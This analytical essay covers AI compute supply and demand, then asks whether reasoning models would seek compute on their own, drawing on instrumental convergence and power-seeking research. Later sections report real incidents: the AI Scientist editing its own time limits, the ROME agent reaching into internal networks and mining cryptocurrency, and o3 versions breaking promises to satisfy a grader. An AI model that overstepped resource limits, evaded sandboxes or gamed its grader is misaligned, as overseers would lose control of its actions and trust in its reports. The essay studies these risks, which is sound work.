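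On the supply side, Epoch imagined that all 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A chip handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which is usually limited by how fast it can read from memory. Epoch calculated the time for each stage, allowed for the ways providers overlap the two, and adjusted the result to match 111 real test runs.

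| Length of prompt for every 1,000 tokens of output | Worldwide capacity, output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Changing only the length of the prompt changes the result by a factor of 40. Epoch took the shortest of three lengths as typical of general use and the two longer ones as typical of agents, whose prompts include long records of their earlier work. It expects capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

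Demand is much harder to measure. Epoch based its estimate on the heaviest users. Some Apple software engineers reportedly may use up to $300 of tokens a day, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If all of the about 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it at similar rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. To estimate growth, Epoch used the number of tokens Google processes and an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View, both of which have been rising about tenfold a year.

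If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand rises about 2.9-fold a year relative to supply. With short prompts, demand would exceed the capacity of these chips around mid-2027 on the high estimate and after 2029 on the low one. With the longest prompts, the high estimate was already eight times capacity at the end of 2025, and the low one would exceed capacity within a year. Epoch concludes that a shortage is probably near, particularly for agents, but stresses that its estimates are highly uncertain.

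The tenfold growth is the weakest part of the comparison because it counts tokens that providers served, and they can't serve more than their chips produce. If tokens served grew ten times while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4 times, providers must have moved to smaller or more efficient models, or made fuller use of their chips. Some of the growth therefore reflects cheaper tokens, and is weak evidence of what customers would buy at a fixed price and quality. Epoch acknowledges that nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the totals are. The capacity figures are also a rough measure of the world's supply, since the Nvidia chips in the calculation provide only about 40% of AI computing power, and companies need some of that power for training.

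A newer estimate of the growth in supply is higher. In November, Li combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs agents, and estimated that capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Raw computing capacity, measured as 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold over the same year. Li's figure is higher because the index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also counts memory and communication between chips, which have improved a great deal in newer chips. The figure measures what the chips could do, not how much customers used them. If demand grew tenfold a year, it would still outpace supply, but the ratio of demand to supply would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.9-fold.

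Companies' behaviour in 2026 is consistent with a shortage. Epoch notes that Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at busy hours. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, an article from the spring, reports that Amazon blamed "capacity constraints" for limiting its growth, and that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked computing power. The article also reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March, partly because of coding tools.

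### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. A study by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), estimates that it fell 47% a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold a year, which is four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Earlier work by Epoch AI found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, but the fastest were so recent that they might not last.

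Bills for computing power have grown, whereas they would have shrunk if buyers wanted only a fixed level of performance. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending is rising about threefold a year.

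Under the formula, cheaper tokens don't change spending per task, so growth on this scale has to come from more tasks, more valuable tasks, steeper curves, or uses other than answering questions, such as training. Buyers seem to be moving to more expensive work. Gundlach and colleagues find that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models, even as the price of matching earlier performance fell.

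The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that inference costs per agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028. It estimates that a task given to a reasoning agent already costs the provider at least five times as much as a simple chatbot exchange. By the formula, spending five times as much per task is worthwhile only if the tasks are worth five times as much or the curve is five times as steep. Gartner doubts that value will rise as fast as cost, and calls the combination of cheaper tokens and larger bills the "Inference Paradox".

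A better model can instead reduce what customers spend on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Anthropic's IPO filing, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Either a lower price per token or fewer tokens per task could produce that saving.

### What the extra tokens are for

Total token use is the number of users times tasks per user times tokens per task. Longer reasoning directly raises only tokens per task.

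The largest claimed effect comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. Its paper *What Is the Impact of Claws on Token Usage?* (2026) says reasoning models increase token usage roughly a hundredfold, and suggests that autonomous agents, which it calls claws, could add another thousandfold because they run continuously. It gives no calculation for either figure. For comparison, R1's answers to competition problems, where long reasoning is especially useful, had about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o's.

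Each user also switches from ordinary models to reasoning models only once. The switch can greatly increase tokens per task, but tenfold growth every year would require answers to keep getting longer at that rate, or some other source of growth.

Agents are the most likely other source. The venture capital firm a16z studied OpenRouter's traffic and found that the fastest-growing use was what it calls agentic inference, in which a model plans, uses tools and revises its work over many steps. Prompts were getting longer and sessions had more turns. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that agents' conversations reuse a lot of earlier text and can grow long enough to strain the chips' memory.

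Agents use much of their token total for reading. Epoch's middle case assumes 25,000 tokens of prompt for every 1,000 of output, which includes reasoning. If such an agent doubled everything it wrote in one request, its total tokens would rise by only about 4%. Chip time would rise by more, because writing a token takes longer than reading one. Totals such as Google's, which probably count both the tokens models read and those they write, are a poor measure of how long models think.

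Most of the spending also seems to be on programming. Rijo reports that people who use Claude Enterprise for work other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. An Apple engineer who used the full $300 allowance every working day would cost about $6,000 a month. The true gap is probably smaller, because the Apple figure is a maximum rather than an average. But heavy spending suits programming, since a working program can be worth a lot and tests can often check it.

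### How much of the demand to credit to test-time scaling

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as test-time scaling. An agent that works on a program for six hours uses far more inference compute on one task than a chatbot that suggests a few lines. If all of that compute counts, test-time scaling probably accounts for most of the recent growth in demand. Its share is much smaller if only longer thinking about the same question counts, because the agent is doing a task the chatbot would not have done.

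There is a good case for the broader view, because agents depend on models that can plan, notice mistakes and change course, and training for long reasoning strengthens these habits. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores on Epoch's index of general ability have risen faster since developers added reasoning to models in late 2024. Tillman thinks test-time scaling probably caused the speed-up. More capable models attract more users and more valuable tasks, so test-time scaling can increase demand even among people who never change the effort setting.

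Longer reasoning also increases the compute needed for training, because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate answers. R1-Zero generated more than five million answers during its reinforcement learning, and a model that reasons ten times as long needs roughly ten times the inference compute to generate as many. Treating training and inference as entirely separate would overlook this increase.

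The labs also use their own agents heavily. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values OpenAI researchers' use at the prices customers pay. The figure shows demand for inference that no customer pays for, but it doesn't separate longer tasks from more agents. The trend also can't last long, because doubling every month for a year would be a 4,096-fold increase.

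One argument that test-time scaling plays a minor part is that companies buy compute according to the revenue they expect. A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so nobody orders one in response to the accuracy of individual answers. *The Compute Crunch*, by saanyaojha, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining the decision almost entirely in terms of revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which by Amodei's estimate would justify $5 trillion of compute over five years. saanyaojha presents the passage as an argument for restraint, since a company that buys that much compute has to earn the revenue it planned for. By October, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion, according to Stewart.

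Revenue forecasts don't settle whether better answers make companies buy more compute. Customers pay for what the models can do, and the models can do more partly because they think for longer. But Amodei's calculation doesn't include compute per question, so its result would be the same if revenue grew because ten times as many people asked short questions.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the planned sale of shares, gives investors another reason for the company to buy compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads its central business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI. The filing warns that Anthropic's business will otherwise lose to its rivals. The relevant returns are therefore those of the whole research programme, including experiments and training runs. The motive is partly the kind of rivalry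 that makes companies spend more than they would without competitors.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, although their share is growing. So even if a theory about reasoning models fully explained OpenAI's and Anthropic's purchases, it couldn't explain all chip sales.

Forecasts for the new chips also focus on how many workers they could replace or assist. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes the spending on data centres as a bet on agents that can do people's jobs. It estimates from memory shipments that chips produced through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. Stewart puts the range at 30 to 170 million agents, which, running nonstop, would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Whether there will be enough work for them is an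 open question. In the formula, the spending is a bet on *N*, the number of tasks, far more than on the budget for each task.

If providers had found a way to get the same answers with half the tokens in a year when they were rationing customers, they would probably have used the spare capacity to serve more people rather than buy fewer chips. This suggests that longer reasoning was not their main reason for buying chips. Anthropic fits this pattern, since the filing that reported a 40% fall in cost per task also set out plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. The two totals presumably count different agreements.

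On this evidence, longer thinking about each question is probably a minor direct cause of companies' compute purchases, while the usefulness of models that can work for hours is a major indirect cause. The available figures don't support a more precise estimate, which would require a breakdown of the labs' compute by training, customer and task, and a measure of how many of those tasks a model with less time to think could have done.

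Companies that buy compute carry the risk if the indirect effect weakens. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's commitments are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. If demand slowed, the company would still have to pay for the chips, even if its models' accuracy kept rising steadily with the logarithm of compute.

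## Whether a reasoning model would seek compute for itself

Companies bought compute in 2026 because they expected customers to pay for what it produced. An AI system would need some other reason to get more compute than its operator gave it. The machine in the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe has such a reason, and the argument behind the story rests on four premises:

- The system has a goal that lasts beyond the task someone gave it.
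- More compute always helps with that goal.
- The system counts no cost that would make it stop.
- It can obtain more compute.

If all four are true, the system's consumption of compute has no natural end. If only some are true, it might still take more than its share, but it would eventually stop.

### Resources as a means to almost any end

The general form of the argument goes back to *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which warned that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. Omohundro expected advanced systems to have several drives, including drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares) names computing power as one resource such a system would have an incentive to acquire.

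Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Bostrom's thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, including survival, self-improvement and resources. In a later book, he wrote that an AI whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of π would, in many situations, have a reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources".

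Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A reasoning model could likewise seek compute without feeling an urge to, if it worked out that more compute would help and acted on that conclusion.

### Free compute and compute with a price

Whether such an agent would ever stop seeking compute depends mainly on the price it pays. With logarithmic returns, each extra unit adds less than the one before but always adds something. An agent that gets compute free therefore has no reason to stop, while one that pays for it should stop when a human buyer would, once another unit costs more than the gain is worth.

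Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so the formula must fail at some point, but the agent may still have a reason to seek more compute. If accuracy keeps rising towards 100% without reaching it, each extra unit of free compute still improves accuracy slightly. Free compute stops being attractive only if the curve becomes completely flat or turns down.

An agent may keep seeking resources even after it finishes its task. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before. But if checking has no downside and the agent has no better option, it will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks.

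This reason for wanting compute is weak, because even a tiny cost would remove it. Suppose a finished task has a 1% chance of containing an error, each independent check finds an existing error 90% of the time, and a correct result is worth $1,000.

| Check | Chance that it finds an error | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9% | $9 |
| Second | 0.09% | $0.90 |
| Third | 0.009% | $0.09 |
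| Fourth | 0.0009% | $0.009 |

If checking a solved problem costs one cent per check, the agent should stop after three checks. If the price fell by a factor of ten thousand, it should stop after seven. On an unsolved problem with logarithmic returns to compute, the same fall in price would lead the agent to use ten thousand times as much compute. An unsolved problem is therefore a far stronger reason to acquire cheap compute than doubt about a solved one.

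Delay is also a reason not to seek more compute. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would just make the person wait. The invented model from the first section has a 65% chance of being right with a million tokens and an 80% chance with ten million. Spending time to acquire the extra compute would be worthwhile only if the answer lost less than about 19% of its value in the meantime.

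Bostrom argues that impatience wouldn't stop an AI from expanding into space, because an agent that cares less about the distant future discounts the later costs of expansion as well as the later benefits. This argument works only when the costs and benefits come at about the same time, so it doesn't apply to an agent that, to seek more compute, would have to postpone an answer somebody wants today.

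### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the argument a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their model and criticises it. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It values rewards less the later they come, by a factor of γ per step. The power of a state *s* is

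Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the state itself, *V*\* is the total discounted reward if the agent makes the best possible choices from there, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. Power is roughly how well an agent could expect to do from a given state if nobody knew which goal it would have.

Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5. A state from which the agent can move to any of *n* others, and stay there, has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.75 with three options, 0.91 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred.

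Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have more power, in this sense, under most goals, and that keeping its options open tends to be best for the agent. "Most" here means most of the ways to assign the same set of rewards to different states. For example, four different rewards can be assigned to four final states in 24 ways. If one of those states is shutdown, the highest reward is in another state in 18 of the 24 assignments, so a patient agent would avoid shutdown in three quarters of cases.

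The theorem concerns an agent's options and does not directly address computers. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but Thorstad objects that they don't argue for this at length. Another difficulty may be that, by the numbers above, going from ten options to a hundred adds only 0.08 to the agent's power, so an agent that had to give up much to get the other ninety might reasonably not bother.

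Thorstad also challenges the counting. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. With 20 dream states and three others, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 20 out of 23 cases. By the same reasoning, most agents should choose to count sheep forever, and designers would have an easy way to make them safe. A defender of the theorem might reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also undermines the conclusion about shutdown.

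### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take. People sometimes reply that a superintelligent AI could get resources so easily that the downsides would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so assuming the downsides are small means already assuming something about the agent's desires.

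To see what follows from rationality alone, Gallow works out which choices an agent with randomly picked desires would be more likely than chance to make. He finds that the agent favours choices that leave less to luck, keep its desires from changing, and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources or to improve its own abilities.

Thorstad separates the argument into three claims of increasing strength. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that many agents are likely to pursue them, and the third is that agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

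An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), applies this to a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares that comes closer to the Riemann story. Their agent divides resources among regions of the universe. It is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. Thorstad regards this as a claim about what the agent would trade away rather than about convergence. An agent that cared only about a proof would drain every region that wasn't helping to find it, but one that also cared about people might not.

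In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) replies to both critics. He replaces Turner's grid of states with decision trees, which can represent a much wider range of choices, and drops the assumption that the agent collects a reward at every step. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that some pairs of options cannot be ranked by how much power they give. For instance, one option might give an agent more computers and another more money. Without knowing the agent's goals, nobody could say which gave it more power.

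Tarsney thinks the argument predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Whatever an agent wanted, being able to bring about any outcome would serve it at least as well as any other option. The argument is therefore more useful for a system far more capable than today's than for an agent deciding whether to take a few extra processors.

All this work is about what an agent would do if nobody knew its goals. A reasoning model's goals are at least partly known. Gallow concedes that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than some random thing, and developers train reasoning models on problems where extra compute often helps. The scaling curves measure how much it helps. The case that compute would be useful to such a model therefore doesn't depend on the theorems. The objection about what the model would have to give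 up to get compute is much more important, because scaling curves don't measure how much it would be willing to give up for a better answer.

### Two recorded cases

The best-known example of an AI system trying to get more computing time comes from a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The system uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when an experiment ran past its time limit, the system sometimes tried to change the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

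This fits the definition of compute-seeking, since the system tried to get more machine time than the researchers had allowed. However, its job included editing the code for its experiments, and the researchers had placed few restrictions on it. Programmers often raise a time limit when a program runs slowly, so the language model could have learned to do this from its training text. It might have adjusted the limit like any other setting, only to finish the experiment. The paper does not report how often this happened.

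In another run, the system wrote code that restarted itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person had to step in. In a third, it saved its progress so often that the files took up nearly a terabyte. Heavy use of resources in these runs doesn't mean the system was seeking them. The endless restarts did nothing for the experiment and look like an ordinary programming mistake. A later retelling, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), says the researchers ran the code in a "controlled sandbox", but the original paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing".

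The second case involves ROME, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on Alibaba's cloud servers to do programming and other computer tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the development team's own paper, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred, and when the researchers compared the times with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

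The agent had tried to reach parts of the internal network and had once opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. It had also used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was part of its tasks or necessary to complete them.

ROME's behaviour is better evidence that an agent can misuse compute than that it will seek compute to solve a problem. Mining took processors away from training. If it didn't help the agent with its tasks, the idea that compute is useful for almost any goal doesn't explain why the agent mined. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but the paper doesn't identify a goal that the mining served. It also doesn't report how many processors were involved, how long the mining lasted, or whether it earned anything.

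The team responded by creating training examples in which an agent meets similar temptations and acts safely.

### Goals that outlast a task

Most current systems have nothing that clearly counts as a lasting goal. Answering a question doesn't change a model's parameters, and the model carries nothing into the next conversation unless the surrounding software saves something. A programming agent usually stops when its code passes the tests.

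Agents that run for days or months weaken this objection. ROME's software, for example, keeps a to-do list that the agent can read and update in later sessions, and stores longer-term memories about the user and the project. An instruction saved in such a list or memory, such as "keep reducing the error rate", could work as a standing goal even if each session lasted only a few minutes.

The goal may not need to last long, either. Sakana's system tried to extend its time limit during an experiment, when extra time could still help. A lasting goal matters more for a project such as building new computers, which might not be useful for years.

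Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goal over time. Gallow finds that it would tend to. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be rational about means without keeping the same ends. If so, a system with a lasting goal might not resist an operator who wanted to change that goal.

### Whether more compute keeps helping

More compute does not always help a single chain of reasoning. R1-32B almost stopped improving at 12,000 tokens, and Claude's August method for the Riemann zeta function had a ceiling of about 68%.

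But an agent can also use compute to start separate attempts, check its results, or run more copies of itself. All of these have diminishing returns too, but diminishing returns alone don't give an agent a reason to stop if compute is free.

AI research is the strongest case for a continuing demand for compute. An agent whose task is to improve another model needs compute for the experiments themselves. Longer training runs and more experiments can help even if thinking longer about each one doesn't. Anthropic's plan to use AI to develop better AI would put agents in this position.

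Human researchers nearly always want more chips, and they usually ask for them and accept the answer. An AI that did the same would have a use for more compute without being dangerous. The worry is an AI that takes compute without asking or after being refused. The usefulness of compute doesn't determine whether an AI will accept a refusal or take the compute anyway, or whether it will ask at all.

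### What the system counts as a cost

Current models show some signs of using tokens sparingly even when they aren't charged for them. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, increasing the number of variables from 3 to 16 raised the number of possible pairs from 3 to 120, but the length of the models' answers grew only in proportion to the number of variables. Some developers also penalise length in training. While working on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude launched fewer subagents than it could have.

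None of this shows that a model would refuse compute that it predicted would help. R1-Zero's training did not penalize extra tokens, and the model used more of them as they improved its score. An agent with a fixed compute budget that it can't save for later is in a similar position, because it gives up nothing by using another unit until it reaches the limit.

An agent that manages its own money would have to pay for compute, and could stop buying when the expected gain no longer justified the price. It might still spend a lot before then. Given the slope in the invented example, an agent that valued success at $1 billion should spend $65 million, and one that valued it at $1 trillion should spend $65 billion.

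A price on compute also reflects only the agent's own costs. If the agent could use someone else's processors without permission, it would pay nothing for them, whatever the owner paid. The harm to the owner would affect its decision only if it cared about the owner or expected to be caught. In Yudkowsky's second version of the Riemann story, the machine kills everyone because its designers gave it a goal in which other people's lives don't count, and a price on electricity would not fix that goal.

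Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind often describe an AI that is both too clever and too foolish, since it can defeat humanity but cannot see, or does not care, that doing so would be wrong. In his 2026 paper, he describes telling GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and said its aim would be to save lives. This is good evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as literally as the machines in older stories, but only weak evidence of how a model would act if cutting corners would help it succeed.

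### Getting hold of more

Most systems can use only the compute an operator has set aside for them. The operator limits the tokens, the running time and the number of agents, and may block internet access. ARC Prize saw no attempt to break out when it let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs in a sandbox.

The Sakana and ROME cases show that such limits can be weaker than the people who set them think. Some agents also have permission to start other agents, as Claude did in August, and a company could let an agent rent servers on the company's behalf. With such permissions, an agent could use a lot of compute without breaking into anything.

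The supply of existing computers would still limit an agent that sought more compute. In 2026, providers were so short of chips that they rationed their own customers, so an agent that wanted many more would have had to take them from people who would notice. A firewall caught ROME's activity even though nobody had been looking for it. Turning the solar system into computers would require mining, manufacturing and construction on an enormous scale, against human opposition, and ROME's misuse of a few processors is not evidence that an agent could do that. An AI that could would have something like the near-absolute power for which Tarsney thinks the general argument works best.

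### What reinforcement learning favours

Present systems may lack a goal that would lead them to seek compute, but training could give future systems one. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to pursue a high score for its own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

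A model usually behaves the same way whether it is optimizing for its grader's approval or for what its developers intend. To distinguish the two, the researchers took versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. They then gave both copies a programming task in which breaking an explicit promise would help them finish.

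| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended much more on what the grader supposedly preferred, and it sometimes broke the promise even though its reasoning acknowledged the conflict. A model can evidently understand what its developers want and still do something else, so GPT-4o's sensible answer about cancer research is only limited reassurance. On coding tasks where the grader, users and developers supposedly preferred different styles, o3 also sided with the grader more as training went on.

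OpenAI had not given these versions safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 it released would behave. The researchers warn that reward-seeking can depend on the kind of task, and that models can recognise the tests. GPT-5.5 treated one conflict between a grader and users as a test and chose the users' preference. The trend also may not hold for every model. In the course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no effect.

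A reward-seeking model would not always seek compute. It would have a reason to seek more if it believed that the grader looked only at the final answer, but to use less if it believed that the grader penalised long reasoning or exceeding limits. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, meaning the attempt it is working on now. Such a model would have no use for compute that arrived after the episode ended.

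A model might instead seek reward to protect some longer-term aim, for example by avoiding changes to its parameters. Such a model would be much closer to the machine in the Riemann story. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish the two motives, because both make a model try to satisfy its grader while the grader is observing it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still take over if the training was varied enough.

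*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

A trait therefore spreads if the attempts that show it tend to earn more reward than the others, even when the trait isn't the reason. Suppose a model takes extra compute in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 40% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward. The table compares this case with two others. In one, the developer detects half of the attempts that take extra compute and gives them no reward. In the other, the model never takes extra compute to begin with.

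| Rounds of training | Taking compute goes unnoticed | Developer detects half the cases | Model never takes compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 46% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 86% | 1% | 0% |

Real training is less regular than this, but the example shows how much detection matters. It could also explain ROME's mining, which might have spread because it tended to occur in attempts that succeeded for other reasons. The team's paper doesn't provide the data to test this.

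*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows that training cannot make a trait more or less common if no attempt ever shows it, even if the trait would earn more reward. The last column illustrates this result. If developers train an agent only where it has no way to get extra compute, they don't teach it whether to take compute. Its behavior when it first gets the opportunity then depends on more general habits, such as whether it respects other limits.
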